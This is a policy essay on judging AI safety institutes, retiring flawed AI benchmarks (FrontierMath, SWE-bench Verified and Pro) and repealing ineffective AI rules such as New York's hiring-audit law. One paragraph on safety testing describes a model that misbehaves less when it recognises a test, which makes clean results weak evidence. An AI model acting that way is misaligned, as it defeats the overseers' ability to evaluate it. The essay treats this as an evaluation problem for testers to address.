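The reported reasons for these changes concerned regulation, a director's former employer, secrecy and coordination. None was based on a measurement of how well the centre found faults, and officials could easily have tested some of the decisions. Before halting publication, they could have given the centre's past reports to one group of security specialists and withheld them from another, then checked whether the first group broke into test systems faster. Before moving staff to the White House, they could have counted how often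 the centre's results reached decision-makers in time, then repeated the count six months after the move.

Outsiders now have little evidence for judging the centre. In August the administration finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it had not released the document. The administration later declined to give key papers on the framework to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite agreeing in September to settle a lawsuit over them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. TSA's control of the evidence helped its behaviour-detection program survive for years. The same kind of control could protect a bad centre, or make a good one easy to close because its defenders would have no results to cite. An independent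 board with access to classified records could still review the centre, as one did for the phone-records program.

### What Britain's institute has to show

Britain's AISI is much larger than the US centre. The Associated Press put the US centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer counted about $15 million for 2026, including half of a $10 million loan, and put AISI's budget at almost six times that. Although their US figures differ, both comparisons imply that AISI spends between $80 million and $90 million a year. AISI also has more than three times as many staff as the US centre.

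Neither institute has direct power to regulate, but AISI has published much more about leading American models, including the results from its simulated networks. It also appears to have more influence inside government, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI.

The best evidence that companies use AISI's findings comes from their own safety documents. Transformer reported that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, and none from the US centre. This suggests that AISI's testers find real faults and that companies take them seriously. To establish that the models became safer, one would also need to know whether the company fixed each fault, whether the fix survived a retest, and whether the company's own staff had already found the fault.

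The zero for the US centre is hardly any evidence that its testers are worse at their jobs than AISI's. If the companies had listed six AISI findings, and findings rose in proportion to budget, we would expect about one from the US centre, and the chance of seeing none would be about 37% (e^−1). A company might also leave out a finding that it received in confidence. The comparison does give some reason to think that AISI has done more, as one would hope given its larger budget.

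On 23 October 2026, Taylor asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) whether AISI was still fit for purpose. Taylor credited it with keeping Britain in touch with the US and China as they develop more powerful AI agents, but saw it in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew. The same day, the government announced an extra £120 million ($161 million) for the institute, about two years of spending at the present rate, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

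The government argued that Britain would get the economic benefits of AI only if it could withstand hacking, biological and other AI-enabled threats. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) likewise presented the wider package as a way to unlock AI's opportunities and keep the country safe. That is a good reason to have an institute that works, but the government could make the same argument for one that didn't. An official review could gather evidence of whether AISI works by asking it and the companies for a dated list of findings and the results of retests, and by planting faults that AISI's staff didn't know about.

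People in Washington worry about an AI safety institute being close to political power, but in Britain that closeness looks like a strength. In November, AISI's directors published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Political control is a risk in both countries, but when an institute publishes detailed results, outside researchers can repeat some of the tests and notice if the official account has changed. Putting the US centre under the White House would be less worrying if it could still publish what it found about American models.

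### Closing one part or the whole institute

It seems natural to judge each kind of work an institute does separately and close the parts that fail. Evidence usually concerns one kind of work at a time, and a strong testing team is no reason to keep a useless standards office. The US government has in effect already treated the parts differently, by halting most reports on American models while assessments of Chinese models continued.

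But the parts share costs and help each other, so judging each one separately can lead to a bad decision. Suppose an institute spends $15 million a year on testing, $10 million on research into methods, and $15 million on computers, security and managers that both need. The expected benefit is $28 million from testing and $8 million from research. But the testers rely on the research, and without it the expected benefit of testing would fall to $23 million.

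| Choice | Yearly cost | Expected benefit | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both | $40 million | $36 million | −$4 million |
| Close the research | $30 million | $23 million | −$7 million |
| Close the institute | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Closing the whole institute is the best of the three choices, and keeping only the testing is the worst. Yet a government that reviewed each part separately would keep only the testing, because testing returns nearly twice its own cost and research returns less than it costs. If the benefits were slightly larger, keeping both would be best. A government should therefore collect evidence on each part but also estimate what the institute would be worth without that part.

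Before closing an institute, officials would also need to check what other agencies do, and the answer might be secret. If the US centre closed, the classified process from the June order could continue to measure hacking ability. But as Budd describes it, the order doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons, which the centre also covers. Stopping the centre's hacking tests might therefore lose little, while stopping its biological tests could end most of the government's independent work in that area.

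Gradual cuts can also dismantle an institute without anyone having to argue that the country doesn't need it. The institute might lose its publications one year and its directors the next. A rule that requires reviewing only individual parts makes this easier. One remedy is to require a decision on the whole institute once cuts pass some limit, such as the loss of a third of its staff or any one of the five kinds of work.

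Congress has considered moving the centre instead of cutting it. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which would put the centre into law, also calls for a study of taking it out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State. The Commerce Department's job is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding fault with a fast-growing industry. The Energy Department has supercomputers and long experience of national security work. Moving the centre makes sense if people ignore it because of where it sits in government. If its tests are poor, a move won't improve them, and the centre will probably lose some of its staff.

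Nobody seems to know how much the work should cost. Roll Call reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill but wanted $100 million a year instead of its $20 million, told colleagues it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required", and the same uncertainty applied to the number of technical experts. The Cato Institute thought $100 million would cover the forecast costs with a generous margin. The fivefold range is unsurprising, since nobody has settled how many models the centre should test, or how thoroughly.

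The centre has defenders in industry, unlike the Office of Technology Assessment, which had few supporters outside Congress. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Companies may find its tests useful, but they may also prefer a friendly tester without legal powers to a regulator that has them. Their support is therefore weak evidence that the centre reduces risk.

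### When the cause lies outside the institute

An institute that has to ask companies for access, and then ask them to fix what it finds, can test well and still achieve nothing. A rough measure of its effect is the product of three shares: the share of important models it receives in time, the share of those models' dangerous faults it finds, and the share of the faults found that companies fix.

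Suppose two institutes each receive 90% of the important models. The first finds 80% of the dangerous faults in them, but companies fix only 20% of what it reports, so about 14% of all dangerous faults get fixed (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2). The second finds only 30%, but companies fix 90% of those, so about 24% get fixed. A government that looked only at the share of faults fixed would close the first institute, even though its testers are much better. If a new law made companies fix 90% of what the first institute reports, that share would rise to about 65%.

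Something like this may have happened in Washington in June 2026, when the government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and the company suspended access for everyone. The centre had apparently tested one of the models days earlier, and its director had reportedly received a briefing on the technical capabilities. Transformer concluded that the centre's evaluations had little influence on what followed, and that the outcome depended on a struggle among senior officials and business leaders. If so, a better test would probably not have changed the outcome.

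Limited access can also make tests worse. Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the two institutes could run only some of their hacking evaluations. Their overall estimate of its hacking ability came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks and had a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models. For the closed American models in the comparison, they had tested versions with the safeguards switched off, which requires the company's help.

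Outside researchers could test an institute's staff without relying on companies. They would plant faults in models that anyone can download, as Sheshadri and colleagues did for *AuditBench*, and give the institute full access to them. If the institute still missed most of the faults, it couldn't blame a lack of legal power. If it found them, its staff would have shown they can do the work, and attention should turn to why the institute can't get models in time or why nobody acts on its reports.

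The institute could keep a dated log of the access it requested, when the company answered and what the institute received. Without a log, an institute could blame the companies every year and nobody could check. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have partly addressed this by requiring the centre to tell Congress where gaps in its legal authority hindered its work.

Taxpayers get little from an institute that everyone ignores, even if its staff are excellent. If the institute isn't at fault, that is more a reason to change the arrangement than to keep paying for it. A government that believes in the tests can require companies to submit models and respond to findings. If it won't do that, it can let the institute publish, so that customers and journalists can put pressure on companies. Publication is one of the few ways an institute without legal power can influence companies,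 so the American halt is more damaging than a similar limit on a regulator would be.

A government might still keep an institute with no influence because it may need the staff later. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that a frightening event could suddenly create interest in strengthening the US centre. If the chance of this is 20% a year, and having a trained team ready would then be worth $100 million more than starting from nothing, the expected benefit is $20 million a year, twice the centre's regular budget. If the chance is 5%, the benefit is only half the budget and the argument fails. It also fails if the good testers leave before they are needed, so a government that relies on this argument has to pay for a team worth keeping.

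## Retiring AI evaluations that no longer measure what they should

AI tests often go out of date faster than the institutes that run them. In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI added a hardest level, Tier 4, to FrontierMath, its benchmark (a fixed set of scored tasks used to compare models) of original mathematics problems. Most of the Tier 4 problems came from professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each turned a few weeks of research into a question whose answer a computer could check. The best model solved about 5% of the tier. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 量子位, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

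A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. A benchmark can also stop measuring what it should long before any model scores high on it.

### Seven reasons to stop using a benchmark

In *Deprecating Benchmarks*, San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) proposed criteria and a procedure for deprecating benchmarks. Deprecation is a formal notice that people should stop using all or part of a benchmark for current models. They list seven faults that can justify deprecation and expect others to add more.

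| Fault | Example | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Leading models score close to the maximum on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems | Not specified |
| Contamination | A model saw the questions in training and remembers the answers | Remove or vary the leaked questions |
| Statistical bias | Most samples in a test for anomalies are normal, so a model does well by always answering "normal" | Rebalance the samples |
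| Annotation errors | Researchers found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined in MMLU, a test of general knowledge | Correct a few errors; drop the part or the whole test if there are many |
| Obsolete task | One benchmark gives making words from jumbled letters as much weight as reasoning about causes | Full deprecation |
| Invalidated assumptions | A test asks for one fact hidden in a long text, but real searches usually need several | Full deprecation |
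| Semantic drift | Labels for offensive language stay fixed while usage changes | Not specified |

Full deprecation retires the whole benchmark. Partial deprecation keeps the sound questions and repairs or removes the rest, so it is closer to restructuring than to termination.

The procedure begins with a regular assessment, in which the benchmark's maintainers check the latest scores, read published criticism and ask users about problems. If the benchmark needs to change, they publish a report that explains the fault, which parts remain valid, how to read old results, what to use instead and when the change takes effect. They notify users through the channels that first publicised the benchmark, and directly contact anyone who relies on it for important decisions.

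Governments and industry bodies could also deprecate a benchmark, which helps when its developers no longer maintain it. San Joaquin and colleagues imagine a university group that built a test of whether models can help make controlled chemicals, and then ran out of money. A safety institute asks the group to retire the test and, if it gets no reply within a set period, issues the deprecation notice itself. In an urgent case, the institute could act first and tell the group afterwards. The developers could appeal, so the institute would have to name a contact, set a timetable and consider partial deprecation instead. Independent experts would review the decisions.

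They suggest that authorities could block access to models because the developers tested them on deprecated benchmarks, which seems too strong. This would speed up the retirement of those benchmarks, but it could also punish a developer for publishing an extra result. Requiring a result on the replacement benchmark would have most of the same effect.

### Putting numbers on the criteria

The framework sets no numerical thresholds. San Joaquin and colleagues compare their criteria to case law, in which precedents build up over time. That approach is reasonable for semantic drift, which is hard to quantify, but thresholds for some of the other criteria could be set before anyone sees a result.

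For saturation, a benchmark stops being useful for comparing the best models when the gap between the top score and 100% is smaller than the differences it can reliably detect. If two equally good models each solve a share p of n problems, chance alone will typically separate their scores by √(2p(1 − p)/n). Requiring the remaining gap, 1 − p, to be at least twice that size gives a simple threshold for replacement:

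p = n / (n + 8)

The current version of Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. That leaves 41 for scoring, so the threshold is 84%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 83.0%, was just below it, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 90.2%, was past it before GPT-6 Astra got 40 of the 41 right. A benchmark with 500 sound problems would not reach its threshold until a model scored 98.4%. (The formula treats the two models' results as independent. Comparing them problem by problem would detect somewhat smaller differences, so the threshold errs towards early replacement.)

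A maintainer might promise to repair a benchmark if more than 5% of a random sample of its questions have errors, and to retire any section where more than 25% do. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions had errors, so under this rule its maintainer would repair the benchmark and retire the virology section, which exceeded the 25% limit.

The sample has to be random, because known errors can be a small fraction of the total. In October 2025, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of FrontierMath's problems and cautiously assumed 10% (*Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*). Epoch's later review found errors in 42%. A rule that counted only known errors would not have flagged the benchmark, while a thorough check of 50 random problems should have found about 21 faulty ones. Reviewers in 2025 might have missed some of those, because they lacked the AI models that have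 since made such checks much easier.

Testers can check for contamination by comparing a model's scores on problems its developer has seen with its scores on problems kept back. OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in FrontierMath's three easier tiers. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those and 42% of the other 53, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The standard error of the difference is about 7.6 percentage points, so the 10-point gap would fall short of a threshold of two standard errors, or about 15 points. On Tier 4, the model did worse on the problems OpenAI had access to, solving 25% of them and 55% of the rest. Epoch considered neither difference significant.

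Because the held-out set is small, this check can expose gross cheating but can't show that a benchmark is clean. If exposure raised scores by 10 points, the 15-point threshold would detect it only about one time in four. Detecting it four times in five would take about 400 problems in each group, more than FrontierMath has altogether.

### What a worn-out test can still show

A saturated test still shows that a capability exists. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step AISI cyber range that the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model finished the range in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Those three successes show that it could take over a small, weakly defended network without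 help, and that finding would hold even if the range could no longer rank models.

Before every model had finished the range, AISI warned in the same report that ranges without defences would soon stop separating the most capable models, and said it would move to defended ones. A newer version of Mythos later completed both of AISI's existing ranges, as the title of The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* indicates. AISI then moved to harder ranges but kept using the old one to measure how far models with downloadable weights lag behind the leaders. When a test is saturated, it is right to believe the result, find a harder test for the strongest models, and keep the old one for weaker models as long as it separates them.

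A saturated test is a poor guide to the speed of progress because it can show only a minimum level of ability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and two models then substantially exceeded that trend, The Decoder reported. If the next model completes every task, its score won't show whether progress has sped up again.

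Correcting a benchmark can also exaggerate progress. FrontierMath scores rose from 5% to 97.6% across two versions of the benchmark, and 19 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems needed correction or removal. But even if the original version marked correct answers to all 19 as wrong, the launch score would only rise to about 8% when counting just the 31 sound problems, so almost all of the progress is real.

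The rise also doesn't show that AI can do research mathematics, because Tier 4 checks final answers, which a model can sometimes find without a proof. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last unsolved problem, said that AI had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, while GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own.

A faulty or contaminated test shows much less. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 coding tasks taken from public software projects. A model reads a description of a problem and writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having three engineers check each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and keeping the good ones. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*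 (2026).

One reason was that the hidden tests rejected correct work. Engineers examined 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

The audit covered only tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or about 16%. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. AI progress might have been slowing, or models could equally have already solved most of the tasks that could be solved.

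The other reason was contamination. Every leading model that OpenAI checked, including its own, could reproduce the original fix or details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score. Nobody could tell from the scores whether memory had produced the rise.

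Bad tests lowered scores and leaked answers raised them, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. A developer should stop using such a score as evidence that a model has or lacks an ability until someone repairs the benchmark. Individual results may still be useful. If a model has seen the answer to a sound question and still gets it wrong, it probably lacks the ability.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a substitute. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro too, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

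The 80.3% score should itself have raised suspicion. An AI-assisted review classed 200 tasks as broken and left 531 sound ones, but a score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, so at least 56 passes must have come from broken tasks. Human reviewers classed 249 tasks as broken, which raises the minimum to 105. Some of these tasks had tests too weak to detect an incomplete fix, but that was the main fault in only about 30 tasks in the AI-assisted review and 69 in the human review. Models presumably passed some of the others by guessing unstated requirements or remembering the solution.

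A safety test can also mislead because a model may behave better when it can tell a test from ordinary use. Inspecting the test's questions would not reveal this problem. Suppose an unsafe model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary situations, but in only 0.5% of situations it recognises as tests. If it recognises none of 200 test situations, the chance that it misbehaves in none of them is about 1 in 29,000. If it recognises all of them, the chance is 37%. A clean record on such a test is therefore weak evidence of safety, though misbehaviour is still good evidence of a problem. Writing new questions won't help if the model recognises those as well. Testers have to make the test more like ordinary use, or examine what the model does in ordinary use.

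### Why poor tests stay in use

The best reason to keep an old test is that we can't tell how much better a new model is than the last one if each is given a different test. San Joaquin and colleagues note that changing benchmarks also disrupts public rankings and can invalidate earlier claims. They add that some benchmarks stay in use because of their historical link with an influential model.

Scores on the same benchmark aren't always comparable, because they also depend on the software used to run the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

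Marketing is a worse reason to keep a test. A company has little incentive to retire one that makes its model look good, and San Joaquin and colleagues cite Meta's tuning of its Llama 4 model for conversational benchmarks. Saturating a test can also be good publicity. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised that the model "saturates" both FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3, and gave the 99.9% figure for ARC-AGI-3.

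Benchmark developers have their own reasons to keep a test in use. A research group may have built software around its test, published papers that depend on the results, and become known for creating the test. The group also understands it better than anyone, so outsiders tend to wait for the group to act.

Laws and company policies can also keep a test in use. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified as part of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage dangerous capabilities. The ability to complete software tasks was a key part of the framework's "Medium" risk level for models acting on their own, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Retiring a test that a policy depends on leaves a gap in the policy, and officials may prefer a flawed test to no test.

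A policy would be safer if it specified the capability to be measured and who chooses the test. A law requiring developers to "measure hacking ability with a test on the institute's current list" could still work after every test on the list had been replaced, unlike a law requiring a score below 20% on a particular benchmark. But this approach gives power to whoever keeps the list, which makes the reports and appeals in the deprecation procedure more important.

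### Replacing a test without losing the record

Epoch AI's revision of FrontierMath is a good example of how to repair a benchmark in public. After OpenAI found more errors than expected while testing its models, Epoch ran its own review, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspicious problems and mathematicians to check them. On 11 May 2026, before the human review was complete, Epoch warned users in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the AI review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released the corrected version on 12 June, with 135 problems changed and 12 removed.

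The old results stayed online, labeled *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, with a dated list of changes. That list shows why testers should keep models' full answers as well as their scores. In January 2026 Epoch had found faults in two Tier 4 problems. For one, only the automatic grader was wrong, so Epoch regraded the stored answers. For the other, the question itself was wrong, so Epoch had to give the corrected question to every model that had scored above 10%. It then restated the scores.

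Overlapping runs, in which testers score the same model on both the old and corrected versions of a benchmark, are just as important. Suppose an old model scores 50% on the old version and a new model scores 70% on the corrected one. The apparent gain is 20 points. If the old model scores 62% on the corrected version, the real gain is 8 points and the correction accounts for the other 12. Testers should do these runs while they still have access to the old model, because a company may withdraw it.

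San Joaquin and colleagues' sample notice for the original SWE-bench allows six months between the announcement and the change. That is enough time for overlapping runs, but it may be too long for a dangerous-capability test when several new models appear in that time. The institute could warn users immediately and allow the six months only for moving old comparisons to the new test.

Epoch had a successor ready before it declared Tier 4 saturated. On 1 September it launched a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Models must supply a proof or disproof that a computer can check in full. Nobody knew the answers when Epoch chose the problems, so none could have leaked. Solutions will eventually reach training data, and Epoch said in advance that it could then set aside any problem solved before a model's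 training data ended and compare all models on the rest.

The new benchmark is too hard for most of the models tested. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems within the limit of $300 per problem, and the other four models solved none, so the benchmark can't rank those four. The old benchmark is too easy to rank the leading models. Testers may also need an intermediate test to cover the range between the two.

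Another approach is to use new questions in each round. The First Proof project gives AI systems ten new research problems per round and publishes the problems, answers and referees' reports afterwards. In October 2026 the best system solved nine, according to First Proof (2026). New problems are much less likely to have leaked, but they make the rounds harder to compare. The top score was two higher than in the previous round, perhaps partly because the new problems were easier. Running an older system on each new set would help show whether the difficulty had changed.

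Both designs also cost more than a traditional benchmark. First Proof brought 30 experts together for two days to grade its answers, and running GPT-6 Astra, one of the first five models tested on the Erdős problems, cost roughly $20,000. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the 
traditional benchmark task as a written one that takes an expert a few hours, is easy to grade, and is still too hard for AI. It argues that new benchmarks will have to give up at least one of those features. First Proof gives up easy grading, while the Erdős benchmark uses problems that human experts don't already know how to solve.

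### Could developers retire the tests they are about to fail?

If developers can declare a test faulty, they may do so when the results are inconvenient. A sceptic could point to OpenAI's decision to drop the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. At the time, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Anthropic's Claude models consistently did better at software engineering than their general ability would suggest.

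The suspicion is fairly weak in this case. OpenAI published its reasons with examples that other engineers could check, and it found contamination in its own models as well as its rivals'. It also moved to another coding benchmark. Still, it ran the audit itself, and when it later withdrew its support for that benchmark, it did not recommend another. This leaves less to judge the company on, even if both decisions were right.

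The problem is more serious for tests of dangerous capabilities, where a high score can force a company to delay a release or add expensive safeguards. A company close to such a score has a strong reason to look for faults in the test, and it will probably find some. Audits found faults in 42% of FrontierMath's problems and about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's. If faults are this common, requiring a developer to prove that a test is faulty gives little protection.

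Honest audits can also bias the choice of tests if developers run them only after unwelcome results. The audit of SWE-bench Verified looked at tasks that a model had failed, which helps find tests that reject correct answers but is likely to miss tests that accept wrong ones. Audits of dangerous-capability tests should follow a fixed schedule and sample both successes and failures.

Developers should be able to propose retiring a test, because they often notice faults first, but someone else should decide. Any test in force when a model's evaluation begins should count for that model, so that the developer can't change the test halfway through. If the test comes into doubt, a reassuring result should stop counting immediately, while an alarming one should stand until the model has taken a replacement test. This would sometimes delay a harmless model because of a faulty test. An appeal with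 a short deadline would limit the delay, and the developer would have a good reason to help build the replacement quickly.

Epoch disclosed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned and owns FrontierMath's original 300 questions, and has the solutions to all but a held-out set of about 50. Epoch still runs its own evaluations and publishes the results, so ownership has not given OpenAI control over the scores. But a government that relies on a company's test for a safety decision should have its own held-out questions, and the right to keep using them if the company retires the test.

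## Repealing AI safety rules that do not reduce risk

A developer can retire an outdated benchmark with a notice, but ending a mitigation mandate usually takes another law. Before repealing a mandate, legislators need to know how it is failing. Companies may avoid it, document compliance without changing what they do, or comply fully without reducing the harm.

Health insurance offers a documented case of paper compliance. Many US states require a doctor to be involved before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica reported that software at the insurer Cigna picked out claims to refuse and doctors signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, and a regulator who checked only for a doctor's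 signature would have found nothing wrong. Cigna disputed the account and said the system sped up payment for routine tests.

New York City's calorie-labeling rule may have been fully obeyed without having any effect. From 2008, restaurant chains had to print calorie counts on their menus, and compliance was easy to check. For *Calorie Labeling and Food Choices* (2009), Elbel, Kersh and colleagues collected 1,156 receipts from fast-food customers in poorer parts of New York and in Newark, which had no such rule. Among the New Yorkers who noticed the labels, 28% said the counts had influenced them, but the study detected no change in the calories people bought.

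That study could easily have missed a small effect. If meals vary by about 400 calories around their average, a before-and-after comparison of two cities with that many receipts has a standard error of around 47 calories. A later study of Starbucks customers found a 6% drop, which would be 48 calories on an 800-calorie meal.

Regulators have reason to redraw a rule's scope if companies are avoiding it, and to enforce it better or require something harder to fake if companies comply only on paper. They have good evidence that the idea behind the rule is wrong only if companies comply fully and the risk still doesn't fall, and they can't observe that until they have dealt with avoidance and paper compliance.

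### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City has the best-documented example of an AI rule that companies can avoid. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bans employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices (quoted in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024).

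Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor to calculate an "impact ratio", the selection rate for one race or gender category divided by the rate for the most favoured category. If a tool selects 90 of 300 men (30%) and 40 of 200 women (20%), the ratio for women is 0.67. The law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaching it, although the figure might help someone sue under ordinary discrimination law. Employers with bad results therefore have the most to gain from deciding that the law doesn't cover them.

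The city's rules make it easy for employers to decide that they are not covered. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters give the score and the interview equal weight needs no audit, and nobody outside the company can see how recruiters weigh the two. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers as having unfettered discretion over whether they are covered, and cites a count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

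*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports a more systematic count, in which 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit, but the rest didn't necessarily break the law. Some don't use such software, and others may have decided that theirs falls outside the rules. The title refers to this situation, in which an outsider can't tell compliance from violation.

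The published audits also have limits. The rules leave auditors to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) reviewed audits done under the law in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* and found problems with the required data and metrics, including the impact ratio itself. Their firm sells a tool for such audits, so they have an interest in improving the law rather than repealing it.

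The rules let an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool, which can make the ratio misleading. Suppose the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women at one firm, and 25 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women at another. The ratio is 0.5 for women at the first firm and 0.5 for men at the second, but combining the data gives 75 of 200 for each sex and a ratio of 1.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how New York City enforces Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective". They looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Even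 if only half of the 17 were real, the department missed most of them.

According to a summary of the audit reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI. Applicants often don't know that software has screened them, so a department that waits for complaints will receive few.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to most of the audit's 13 recommendations. Its promises concern enforcement and do not amend the law. Stricter inspectors would catch employers who plainly should have posted an audit, but an employer could still avoid that duty by giving the software's score slightly less weight.

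The evidence so far doesn't justify repeal, because it shows that the law is narrow and weakly enforced, but not whether a proper audit reduces discrimination. The city could start by requiring every large employer to post either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool, with the reason. This would be a very small burden for most employers. Posting neither would then be a violation in itself, and the department could investigate false statements. If the city did this and audited tools were no fairer than unaudited ones, it would have a good case for repeal.

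### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

Other rules require a person to check the software's decisions. The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and it warns about "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Colorado's new AI law requires "meaningful human review" of some automated decisions. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, treats this as the law's highest-impact obligation.

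A reviewer can introduce more mistakes than they correct. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. If a reviewer overturns 30% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones, they correct 30 mistakes but introduce 45, raising the total from 100 to 115.

More generally, let e be the software's error rate, w the share of wrong decisions the reviewer overturns, and r the share of right ones. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

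w / r > (1 − e) / e

If software gets 10% of decisions wrong, human review reduces the number of errors only when the reviewer is more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. If the software gets 1% wrong, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely. Human review therefore becomes harder to justify as a way to reduce errors as software improves, unless one kind of mistake matters much more than the other. For example, wrongly refusing someone a benefit may well be worse than wrongly granting it.

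Experiments give reason to doubt that reviewers can reliably tell when an AI system is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 80% to 20%. All of them had specialist training and could see the original image, while many reviewers of automated decisions will have less to go on.

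A study of child welfare screening is more encouraging. Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, and for a time a technical fault gave them some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. Cigna's doctors had 1.2 seconds per case, but these workers had the caller's account and the family's records, which gave them grounds to disagree with the score, and they were free to do so.

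These results favour reviewing appeals over reviewing every decision, because people who appeal are more likely than average to have received a wrong one. If 40 of 100 appealed decisions are wrong, the reviewer in the example above corrects 12 and wrongly changes 3, a net gain of 9 without any change in how the reviewer works. But people who never learn that software made the decision won't appeal, so the right to appeal depends on a notice that people read.

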